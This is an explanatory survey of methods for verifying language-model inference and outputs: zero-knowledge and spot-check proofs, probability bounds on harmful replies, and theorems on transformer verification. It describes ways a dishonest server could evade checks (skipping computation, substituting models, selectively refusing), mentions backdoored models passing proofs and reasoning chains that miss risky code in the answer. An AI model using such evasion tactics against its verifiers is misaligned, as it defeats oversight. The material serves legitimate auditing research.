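A customer who receives a valid Sable proof knows what F_O computed, but the published model, which uses the 16-bit floating-point format BF16, might have written something else. On Wikipedia text, F_O and the BF16 version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable next token at 86.3% of positions. F_O's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher than the BF16 version's, while that of an ordinary 8-bit floating-point version, FP8, was only 0.7% higher. Solberg traced about a third of F_O's gap to the 8-bit rounding of queries and keys. Making them more precise would remove that third but add an estimated 30–68% to the proving time.

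Benchmark accuracy fell less than one might expect from these figures. On two Qwen3 models, F_O scored 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points below BF16 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 1.7 and 1.4 points below on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Most of the GSM8K loss for Qwen3-32B came from a change in answer style. F_O began 527 of its 1,319 answers with step-by-step working, compared with 92 for BF16, and those answers were right less often than its direct ones.

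So rounding can change how a model tends to answer, as well as the occasional token. Safety or accuracy results for the BF16 model don't automatically apply to the integer model that the proof covers. A provider could avoid this gap by evaluating F_O, which it would have to serve to customers anyway. Solberg's serving engine for F_O generates tokens as fast as an FP8 engine for a single user. With 32 simultaneous requests, it generates tokens at 79% of the FP8 engine's speed and processes prompts 2.7 times more slowly.

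### How fast the cost has fallen

Proofs of general computations typically take at least 1,000 times as long as the computation itself, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, a system called zkLLM produced proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters, taking around 15 minutes for each proof. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Sable is faster partly because it works with 31-bit numbers. zkLLM does its arithmetic modulo a prime so large that no intermediate value could wrap around, but each operation on such long numbers is slow.

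*NanoZK* (2026), another recent system, still uses a prime of about 255 bits. It produces a separate proof for the embedding step, for each transformer block and for the final step that gives the logits. Each proof is tied to a commitment to the activations passed between layers, so a server can't prove a layer using activations that differ from the previous layer's output.

Anthropic released a prover called FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that such proofs could expose an attacker who tampers with the reply on its way to the customer, as well as catch a cheaper substitute model. Like Sable, FlashProve replaces the floating-point model with an integer one and uses tables for non-linear steps. Anthropic and its academic partners tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17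 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | about 32 billion parameters | 400 billion parameters |
| Text length | up to 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Tokens proved per second on one GPU | 44 (RTX PRO 6000) | 110 (H100) |
| Proof size | 106 to 477 MiB | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check on one core or thread | 19 to 56 seconds | 21 seconds |
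| Covered by a default proof | the whole reply, including sampling | one token |
| Keeps the weights secret | no | yes |
| Protocol proved in Lean | no | yes |

The FlashProve figures for speed, size and checking time come from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). The row on coverage relies on Solberg's description of FlashProve's policies in a comparison with Sable. By default, a FlashProve proof shows only that one token is the most probable continuation of the preceding text. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither policy checks random sampling or detects when the server has cut a reply short.

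A company with a closed model couldn't use Sable as it stands, because every proof opens some positions of the encoded weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a customer could reconstruct the whole model. FlashProve uses a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the statement being proved is true. Preparing the weights takes about 39 minutes, and the resulting commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

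FlashProve's Lean proofs establish that its protocol is sound, complete (honest proofs pass) and zero-knowledge. Its developers also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. Everyday checks use a faster C++ verifier, which agreed with the Lean version on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The prover isn't formally verified. This matters less for the customer, because a correct verifier rejects false statements no matter what program produced the proof, but a faulty prover could leak the provider's secrets.

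Per GPU, proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as long as serving the same model with the inference engine vLLM in FP8, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Sable's ratio is lower, at 41 to 50, but Solberg compares proving with Sable's own integer engine, and an FP8 engine finished the same work 1.7 times as fast in a test with 32 simultaneous requests. If that factor held generally, Sable's ratio against FP8 would be about 70 to 85, close to FlashProve's. At these ratios, a provider could prove selected replies, such as those an auditor asks about, but hardly every reply.

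### Cheaper checks with weaker guarantees

Most of the overhead comes from covering every step. Anchuri and colleagues instead have the server commit to the trace and open only a few parts of it. The verifier picks one number in the output at random, obtains the activations that feed into it, and recomputes it with the committed weights. It then picks one of those activations at random, checks it the same way, and continues down to the input. Checking isolated numbers doesn't work well, because when a server substitutes a different model, the discrepancies tend to appear only in late layers. A path from output to input always passes through those layers, and it ends at an input the server can't alter.

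This cuts the server's extra work from minutes to milliseconds. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test caught every substitution between models that behaved very differently. Several attempts to forge a trace also failed, including one that used gradient descent to search for suitable activations. However, the claim that no forgery can succeed is a conjecture, and the method targets servers that run a substantially different model. If a server alters one of the 5,120 numbers in a fully connected layer and computes everything after it correctly from the altered value, only one calculation in the trace is wrong. A random path finds that error about once in 5,120 tries, whereas Sable would reject the same trace with near certainty.

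Anchuri and colleagues also describe a protocol for customers who send a request to two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the replies differ, the customer repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where the two traces disagree. This takes about 40 rounds for a trillion steps, and the customer then only has to check one small calculation.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher with no part in Anthropic's project, describes another design, which does not use an integer model. The provider serves its model in ordinary floating point while software records the trace. The proof then covers randomly chosen blocks of the computation and shows that each block's output is within the rounding error that the provider's hardware could have caused. Honest inference passed all of Song's calibration tests, which covered 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications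 and about as many rows from other operations.

Song calculates that if a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random samples all miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With the default settings of σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, low enough to deter a prover that can make 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the guarantee applies only when at least a fraction σ is wrong, so a server could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering σ to 0.1 takes 691 samples instead of 105 in each of three categories, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, Song excludes some attacks designed specifically to get around the checks. By one estimate, zeroing the internal state of earlier text above an early layer could save about 70% of the work on the prompt, while the proof would count only about 4% of the computation as wrong. The method is also still slow, taking 450 seconds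 of GPU time to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, in a mode with a weaker security guarantee.

DiFR, the method by Karvonen and colleagues that tolerates rounding noise, adds no work for the server. The verifier reruns the model on the server's tokens with the same sampling seed and measures how far each token departs from the one the seed should have produced. With at most 300 tokens of output, DiFR could distinguish a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits from the original almost without error. In another version, the server also sends compressed fingerprints of its activations, and two tokens are enough to tell the models apart. Rerunning the model once takes far less computation than producing a proof, but as Song points out, the verifier needs the weights, the full text and the seed. A regulator or a partner company might have all three, but customers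 of a closed model don't. Because the method tolerates rounding noise, a dishonest server can also choose between nearly tied tokens and attribute the choice to rounding.

### What a valid proof establishes

Sable's statement consists of the weight commitment, the sampling settings, the prompt, the reply and the customer's random number. A valid proof establishes that F_O, with the committed weights, produces this reply from the prompt, settings and random number. This is a single-run claim in the strict sense, and it holds for every bit.

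The customer still needs to know which model the commitment represents. The model's publisher has to supply the commitment, along with a fingerprint of the tables and other constants, because a server that supplied its own could run a different model and still produce a valid proof. With an open model, anyone can recompute the commitment and the fingerprint from the published weights. The customer also has to see the whole prompt. If the server adds hidden instructions at the start, the proof covers a different prompt from the one the customer sent, and the check fails.

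Even with a genuine commitment, the server has some influence over which replies come with a proof. It can compute a reply and, if the result is unfavorable, refuse to answer until the customer tries again with a new random number. The replies that arrive all have valid proofs, but they are no longer a fair sample of what the model produces. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals for each prompt, or reveal their random number only after the server has committed to answering.

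Like any claim about a single run, the proof does not rule out a false or harmful reply. If the committed model contains a hidden backdoor, its replies still get valid proofs.

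## Enumerating the replies a model could sample

The trace of the reply "408" in the multiplication example doesn't show what the model would write in the other 4.9% of cases, and a single-prompt claim may depend on those replies. Sampling more replies provides only limited evidence about them. If 100 sampled replies contain no insult, the standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of an insult still runs from 0 to about 3.6%, and such intervals can miss the true value up to 5% of the time.

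A program with access to the model's probabilities can follow the branches one by one and add up the probabilities of the replies it has checked.

### The tree of continuations

The possible replies to a prompt form a tree. Its root is the empty reply, and every unfinished reply has one branch for each token in the vocabulary V. A branch stops when the model draws the end marker or the reply reaches a maximum length of L tokens. A path t₁, t₂, …, tₙ has the probability

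μ(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

An oracle is a fixed, decidable test of whether a reply satisfies a property, and it can be as simple as a search for a banned word. The probability that the model's reply satisfies the property is the sum of μ over all complete replies that pass the test.

Nobody can compute this sum by visiting every reply. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the tree has on the order of |V|^L leaves. With a vocabulary |V| of 150,000 tokens and a length limit L of 32 tokens, that is about 4 × 10¹⁶⁵ leaves.

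Almost all of these leaves have negligible probability, though. The probabilities of all unfinished replies of one length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1,000 of them can have a probability above 0.001. An unfinished reply can be 0 to 31 tokens long, which makes 32 possible lengths, so fewer than 32,000 unfinished replies in the whole tree can be that probable, however large the vocabulary is. A server can easily run that many forward passes. How much they prove depends on how much probability the rest of the tree holds.

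### Bounds from a partly explored tree

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, turn this idea into an algorithm. BEAVER stores the part of the tree it has explored in a "token trie", along with the probability of each path. The leaves of the trie form the "frontier". Some are complete replies that the oracle has classified as satisfying or violating the property, and the rest are unresolved. At the start, the only leaf is the empty reply, with a probability of 1. BEAVER then repeats three steps:

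1. Select the unresolved leaf with the highest probability.
2. If it is an unfinished reply, run one forward pass on it and add a leaf for every possible next token.
3. If it is a complete reply, run the oracle on it and record the result.

The algorithm stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it has reached its limit on forward passes.

The lower bound is the total probability of the satisfying leaves, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violating leaves. Expanding a leaf divides its probability among its children, so the probabilities of all the leaves always add up to 1. The gap between the bounds is therefore the total probability of the unresolved leaves. The true value would equal the lower bound if every unresolved reply violated the property, and the upper bound if every one satisfied it. Both bounds are valid after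 every step, and further steps can only tighten them.

Suppose a model's first token is A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.3 and the end marker with probability 0.1. The model ends its reply with probability 0.9 after A and 0.8 after B. Only the reply "B end" violates the property.

| Step | Forward passes so far | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the empty reply | 1 | 0 | 1 |
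| Expand A (0.6) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Classify "A end" (0.54): satisfies | 2 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Expand B (0.3) | 3 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Classify "B end" (0.24): violates | 3 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Classify "end" (0.1): satisfies | 3 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The gap of 0.12 is the total probability of replies that continue after A (0.06) or B (0.06). The true value in this example is 0.76, because none of the longer replies violates the property, but BEAVER can't rule out a lower value until it has checked them.

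Expanding the most probable leaf first reaches a given tolerance in the fewest expansions. A path never becomes more probable as it gets longer, so if an unfinished reply has a probability above ε, so does every shorter reply that it extends. Any method that expands one reply at a time has to expand every unfinished reply with a probability above ε to reach the tolerance, and BEAVER expands only those. This guarantee doesn't cover the width of the gap. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' tests, a search rule that favored branches where it had already found violations settled more prompts than BEAVER's rule but used about 30% more forward passes.

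Two shortcuts make the algorithm practical. At each expansion, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens and counts the probability of the others as unresolved, so the bounds stay valid. When later tokens cannot undo a violation, such as the use of a banned word, BEAVER can run the oracle on unfinished replies and abandon a violating branch at once.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly downloadable models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. Every prompt combined a request with instructions designed to provoke a bad reply. In the privacy task, the model received five names with email addresses and had to give the address for a sixth name. A reply violated the property if it contained any of 3,294 real addresses from Enron emails. In the code task, the model continued a C or C++ program from just before a line that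 a benchmark marks as insecure, and a rule-based detector checked the result. In the toxicity task, the model continued a provocative sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scored the text. Replies could have up to 16 tokens in the privacy task and up to 32 in the other two.

BEAVER certified a prompt as risky if the upper bound on the probability of an acceptable reply was below 0.9, and as safe if the lower bound was at least 0.9. It left the rest open. The table gives the number of prompts in each group as risky / safe / open.

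| Model | Privacy | Code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across the five models, 46% of the code prompts and 21% of the toxicity prompts remained undecided, compared with 6% of the privacy prompts, whose replies are short and predictable. The label "safe" is also weak, because it allows violations in up to 10% of replies.

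The comparison method sampled complete replies and added the probability of each distinct one to the satisfying or violating total. Its bounds were also sound, but it had to generate a full reply for every sample, and repeated replies did not tighten the bounds. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, it certified only 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached almost the same results, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

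Checking a code or toxicity prompt took about two minutes, with 32 prompts running at once. The average code prompt needed 1,139 forward passes, about as many as a model needs to write 36 replies of 32 tokens. A smaller tolerance ε settles more prompts but requires many more forward passes. For Qwen3-4B on code, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of unsettled prompts from 176 to 99 and raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126. Even then, the average gap between the bounds was 0.153. Showing that violations occur less than once in a million replies would require a gap below one in a million.

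The 300 prompts in each task were a random sample from a larger set, so the results also support a statistical claim about that set. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the 10,000 privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models. At BEAVER's average speed on this task, checking all 10,000 for one model would take little more than an hour and make the confidence level unnecessary. The result would still cover only prompts built from the same templates.

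### Searches that can only find danger

Nazeri and colleagues (July 2026) search the same tree for harmful replies only. They use an unrestricted model to write 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt, then take the difference between the two groups' average residual streams as a direction they associate with harm. Their program scores each unfinished reply by combining its probability with how closely its internal states align with that direction, and expands the reply with the highest score. When the oracle classifies an unfinished reply as harmful, the program adds the reply's probability to a running total and stops exploring that branch.

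The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of harm even if the direction is meaningless, because it includes only replies the oracle has judged. A poor direction makes the search less productive. In one test, Nazeri and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B a question about making a bomb and allowed each method 1,000 tokens. Sampling at the model's normal temperature found no harmful reply, which gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 5.2%. The guided search proved a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

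The search showed that the model can give a harmful reply to this prompt, which sampling had failed to do. BEAVER would have left replies this rare unresolved at the tolerances in Wadhwa and colleagues' main tests. But a lower bound on harm can never certify a prompt as safe, since any branch the search hasn't visited might be harmful. The search is also less efficient than BEAVER at showing that harm is common. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran their own implementation of it on 50 toxicity prompts with the same budget as BEAVER, it certified 20 prompts as risky for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 47.

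The same kind of one-sided bound can measure how readily a model reproduces text from its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model, given the start of a passage, continues with almost the original words. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are over a trillion ways to change up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, so the method keeps only the 20 most probable unfinished continuations at each step. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the original. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, whereas reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling would take around 100,000. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B reproduces the exact text with a probability of 0.143, but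 three close versions together have a probability of 0.358.

The method handles 50 tokens, more than BEAVER's 32, because a model that has memorized a passage concentrates its probability on a few continuations. The program also has a known text to compare against. Checking whether any possible reply is harmful offers neither advantage.

### Model checking generated text

Model checking is an older branch of formal verification in which a program explores the states a system can reach. Systems that involve chance are usually modeled as Markov chains, which are sets of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a formal language for questions about such chains. For example, the formula P=?[F φ] is a query for the probability of eventually reaching a state where φ holds.

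*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) treats every partial reply as a state. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, keeps the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or their number reaches a limit k, and sends the remaining probability to a dead-end state. An existing model checker then checks PCTL properties of the result. In one test, the probability that a model would continue the opening words of the novel *Lolita* with five tokens closely matching the original was 0.33 for Gemma-7B and 0.06 for Gemma-2B.

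These answers are exact for the truncated chain, but the chain can omit most of what the model might write. With α = 0.8, a chain for a five-token reply may cover as little as 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the probability, and less if the limit k is reached before α. Even if LLMCHECKER computes a probability of zero for gendered words, the model may still produce them in replies the chain omits. The approach is also slow, taking over nine hours to build and check the chain for five tokens from Llama-2-7B with α = 0.8 and k = 15.

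The same researchers turned the truncated chain into a source of sound bounds a year later. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, prove that for any property φ of complete replies,

P_D(φ) ≤ P_M(φ) ≤ P_D(φ) + D

where P_M is the probability in the model, P_D the probability in the truncated chain, and D the total probability that the truncation diverted. As in BEAVER, the width of the interval is the probability of everything the program did not follow.

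The main test used a small GPT-2 model that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. Its vocabulary has only 53 tokens, and its input format allows 7,840 different parts. A version trained on 15% of the data planned every part in the test set correctly under greedy decoding, but on average the chain could confirm only 90.7% of the probability as leading to a valid plan. The other 9.3% was unresolved. For a version trained on 70% of the data, the confirmed share was 97.4%.

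Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the plans followed the normal order of operations, such as shaping a part before polishing it. The version trained on half the data had a certified probability of at least 0.9 of producing a correctly ordered plan for each of the 2,744 test parts. The bounds are less informative about violations. If no explored path breaks the rule, the lower bound on the probability of a violation is zero, but the diverted paths could still contain violations.

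### Length, entropy and temperature

These methods quickly become less useful as replies get longer. If a model gives each token of its most likely reply a probability of 0.9, the reply's probability falls below BEAVER's tolerance of 0.001 after 66 tokens. At 0.99 per token, this takes 688 tokens. The algorithm then stops following even the most likely reply, and the bounds can stay far apart.

High entropy, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many alternatives, has the same effect on short texts. Wadhwa and colleagues examined reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before they answer. In 301 of these chains, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking decided to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified the answer that followed as risky in nine cases and as safe in one. It could not decide the other 291 because the model could phrase its refusal in many ways, each with a probability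 below the tolerance.

The chains are another obstacle, because BEAVER covers only the answers that could follow one chain. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and separately bounded the answers that could follow each chain. On the code task, they called a chain safe if the detector accepted the last piece of code drafted in it. BEAVER still certified the answer as risky after 11 of 49 safe chains (22%) from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 80 of 164 (49%) from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

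In the cases that the researchers inspected, the draft in the model's reasoning stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer went on to write that line. The detector had accepted the draft only because it was incomplete, so these cases don't show that the models planned secure code and then wrote something else. Someone who judged the models by their reasoning would still have missed the risk. The verdict also depended heavily on the reasoning chain. For the DeepSeek model, nine of the ten code prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others, so bounds for one chain don't establish a claim about the model's answers to a single prompt.

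Lowering the temperature makes enumeration much easier. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens. For Qwen3-4B, the number of open code prompts fell from 144 at temperature 1 to 54 at 0.5. It fell to nine at temperature 0.7 when the sampler also dropped unlikely tokens, as many deployed models do. A provider that always uses one setting can verify that setting, but the certificate doesn't cover other settings, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose a higher temperature. For the better-trained models in Spieker and colleagues' tests, at least 97% of parts had a certified ordering at temperatures up to 1, but the share dropped sharply at 1.3.

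Bounds like these can also change between runs on ordinary inference servers. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER twice with identical settings, three to six of the 300 verdicts changed because the server returned slightly different probabilities. An inference engine with the guarantee that Qin and colleagues proved for Vosti would remove this variation.

Every certificate depends on the oracle that judges the replies. For a question about hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi, the oracle in Nazeri and colleagues' test counts a reply as harmful if it mentions any of three tools. One of them is Scapy, a general-purpose networking library, and one of the replies counted as harmful describes it as a package for network-related tasks. The classifier's threshold also affects the result. In an earlier version of the toxicity test, raising it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B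 from 243 to 201 out of 318. Because replies are checked only up to a length limit, one that turns toxic at the 33rd token passes a test that ends at the 32nd.

### Can a model checker merge the branches?

Model checkers often shrink large trees by merging states that have identical futures. Ten coin tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, but if only the number of heads matters, 11 final states are enough. A language model's tree would shrink in the same way if different unfinished replies gave the same probabilities for everything that could follow.

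A recent proof suggests that this rarely happens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a decoder-only transformer almost surely gives different texts different final states, where the final state is the residual stream at the last token after the last layer. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights.

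For two given texts, the difference between the final states is a very smooth (technically, real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, as a curve has no area. The researchers show how to construct weights that give the two texts different final states, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Randomly initialized weights therefore have probability zero of giving both texts the same final state. Steps of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, almost never flatten a region of possible weights into a set without volume, so training preserves the result.

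Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the final states of 100,000 real prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two that coincided. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two final states was 0.62, far above the collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. The theorem doesn't cover models with rounded (quantized) values or activation functions with sharp corners, and two tokens with identical embeddings would produce collisions.

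Nikolaou and colleagues do not discuss model checking, so applying their result to verification is an inference. Different final states should almost always give at least slightly different next-token probabilities, because the model computes 150,000 logits from only a few thousand numbers in the state. If so, no two unfinished replies have exactly the same probabilities for everything that could follow, and a model checker that merges only exact duplicates would find nothing to merge. LLMCHECKER avoids such merging anyway by giving every state a unique number, so that the model checker can't treat different texts with the same score as the same state.

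Because real computers store numbers with limited precision, some long texts must share a final state, but this probably doesn't make enumeration easier. A state of 5,120 numbers with 16 bits each can take 2⁸¹⁹²⁰ values. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more possible texts than that once the length passes about 4,800 tokens. Texts that share a final state could still diverge later, because attention also uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens.

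The inference still allows coarser kinds of merging. Once a reply has permanently violated a property, its continuations no longer matter, and BEAVER already treats them as one leaf. A checker could also merge replies whose continuations have similar probabilities, given a limit on how much those probabilities could differ over every possible continuation. Computing that limit would require a proof about the network's behavior on a vast number of inputs at once.

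## Theorems on verifying a transformer over every input

Complexity theorists have studied whether a single program could check, for any transformer, whether a claim about it holds for every input. They have proved that no such program exists for some kinds of transformer. For other kinds, one does exist, but in the worst case it would need far more time or memory than any computer has.

### The satisfiability problem

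The most basic question about a transformer's behavior over every input is whether any input produces a certain output. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies this question for encoders, which read a whole text and return one verdict, as a spam filter does, instead of continuing the text. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether a given encoder T accepts at least one text.

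Verifying other specifications reduces to this problem. Suppose T checks configuration files and should accept a file only if every key has a value. One can build a second encoder T′ that accepts exactly the files T wrongly accepts, by adding a few attention heads that detect a key without a value. T meets the specification if T′ accepts nothing, so a program that solves satisfiability could verify T. Conversely, "T accepts nothing" is also a specification, so any verifier general enough to check it has to solve satisfiability. For a language model, "accept" could mean that a banned word is the most probable next token.

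How hard the problem is depends on the encoder's arithmetic and on whether the text has a maximum length:

| Encoders | Texts | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Hardmax attention, detailed position codes, exact numbers | any length | undecidable |
| The same, with logarithmic precision | any length | undecidable |
| Any class that includes the encoders in the top row | at most n tokens, with n in unary | NP-complete |
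| Any class that includes the encoders in the top row | at most n tokens, with n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Softmax or hardmax attention, fixed-width numbers, repeating position codes | any length | decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width numbers, any position codes | any length | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

A problem is undecidable if no program answers every case correctly in finite time. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution, such as an accepted text, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NEXPTIME, the solution and the time to check it can grow exponentially with the problem's size. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it quickly, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

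The encoders in the top row have powerful attention and position codes. Hardmax attention splits its weight equally among the positions with the highest score and ignores all others. The scores pass through a small ReLU network, and the code for position i contains both i and the sum 0 + 1 + … + i. The problem remains undecidable with logarithmic precision, where the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, because the encoder still has enough bits to tell all positions apart.

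The two rows about texts of at most n tokens describe the same search, with n written in unary in one and in binary in the other. Complexity theory measures the time or memory a problem needs relative to the length of the question, and a bound of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 strokes in unary but ten digits in binary. An accepted text of 1,000 tokens is about as long as the unary question and exponentially longer than the binary one.

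An encoder with fixed-width numbers can make only a limited number of distinctions, so one can cut pieces out of a very long text it accepts and it will still accept what remains. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use this to show that if such an encoder has repeating position codes and accepts at least one text, it accepts one of at most exponential length. A finite search can therefore determine whether it accepts any text at all.

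### A tiling puzzle as a transformer

The undecidability proof uses a puzzle in which tiles of finitely many types form a staircase, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. Rules determine which types may be side by side and which may be one above the other, and the types of the first and last tiles are fixed. The problem is to decide whether at least one staircase, of any size, obeys the rules.

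No program can determine, for every set of rules, whether a valid staircase exists. The rules can make each row represent a computer's memory, with the next row showing it one step later. If the last tile stands for "halted", a valid staircase exists only if the computer eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide in general whether a computer will stop.

A text can describe a staircase by listing its tiles row by row. If rows, columns and positions all start from zero, the tile in row i and column j has position i(i + 1)/2 + j, and the tile in the same column of the next row comes i + 1 positions later. The tile in row 2 and column 1, for example, has position 4, and its neighbor in row 3 has position 7. An encoder with four layers can check the whole description:

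1. Two layers work out each tile's row and column from its position code.
2. In the next layer, one head looks at the previous tile, one at the next tile, and one at the tile i + 1 positions later. Small networks then test whether these tiles obey the rules.
3. The last layer collects the results, and the encoder accepts if every test succeeded.

This encoder accepts a text if and only if the text describes a valid staircase. A program that decided satisfiability for all such encoders would therefore solve the tiling puzzle for every set of rules, which no program can do.

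Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether the result also holds for softmax, which real models use. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it does, even for transformers with two attention layers and no information about positions. A head that gives every position the same weight computes each token's share of the text, and from these shares the network can test whether the token counts satisfy a polynomial equation. For example, a transformer can accept exactly the texts in which x, the number of a's, and y, the number of b's, satisfy x² = 2y² + 1, such as "aaabb" (9 = 2 × 4 + 1). Solutions to this equation are easy to find, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has whole-number solutions. As in the tiling proof, the numbers need more precision as the text gets longer.

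### Small transformers with enormous counters

Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, which makes satisfiability decidable but can leave it extremely hard. In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2026) study transformers with unique-hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost or rightmost one. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

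The proof relies on small transformers whose shortest accepted text is enormous. Consider a text that lists all 4-bit numbers in order, each followed by a letter and a # sign:

0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1111b#

At each # sign, an attention head finds the previous # sign. The network then checks that the newer number is one more than the older one, which means that one bit has changed from 0 to 1, every lower bit has changed from 1 to 0, and every higher bit has stayed the same. For four-bit numbers, the shortest text that passes has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. For 20-bit numbers, it has about 23 million, although the transformer only needs to handle 20 bits instead of four.

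Bergsträßer and colleagues then stack such lists into a table, using the numbers as column labels. For each cell, attention can find the most recent cell with the same number, which is in the same column of the previous row. The rows can again be snapshots of a computer's memory, but the memory now has exponentially many cells. A 1,024-bit memory has 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible values. If a program counts through all of them before it stops, the text needs at least one row for each.

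Fixed-precision softmax transformers might be easier to verify than unique-hard ones, because unique-hard transformers can recognize everything they can. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that if two transformers in one fixed-precision class differ, they differ on some text of at most exponential length. Some unique-hard transformers are also easier to verify. If every head looks only at earlier positions and takes the leftmost match, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME, probably because such heads can't pick out the most recent cell of a column.

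### Unlimited text and Rice's theorem

These theorems concern a single forward pass. A model that writes intermediate text can compute more, because it can use that text as memory. To imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, it can write a token for each step that records which symbol the machine wrote on its tape and which way it moved. The model can later use attention to look up the last symbol written in any cell of the tape. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* that transformers that write such steps are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation, if the length of the text is unlimited.

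Rice's theorem then applies. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't. One example is the specification that a model never writes an insult. For any program P, one could build a transformer that simulates P and writes an insult if P halts. A verifier that worked for every transformer could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which no program can do.

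This conclusion doesn't apply to an actual language model, because its numbers have a fixed width and its context has a maximum length. It therefore has finitely many possible prompts, and every run ends. A computer could in principle try all the prompts, as researchers do with very small models, but a model of ordinary size has far too many. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that sees only the model's outputs must try every prompt in the worst case, because the model might violate the specification on any prompt the verifier skips. To avoid trying every prompt, a verifier has to use the model's weights.

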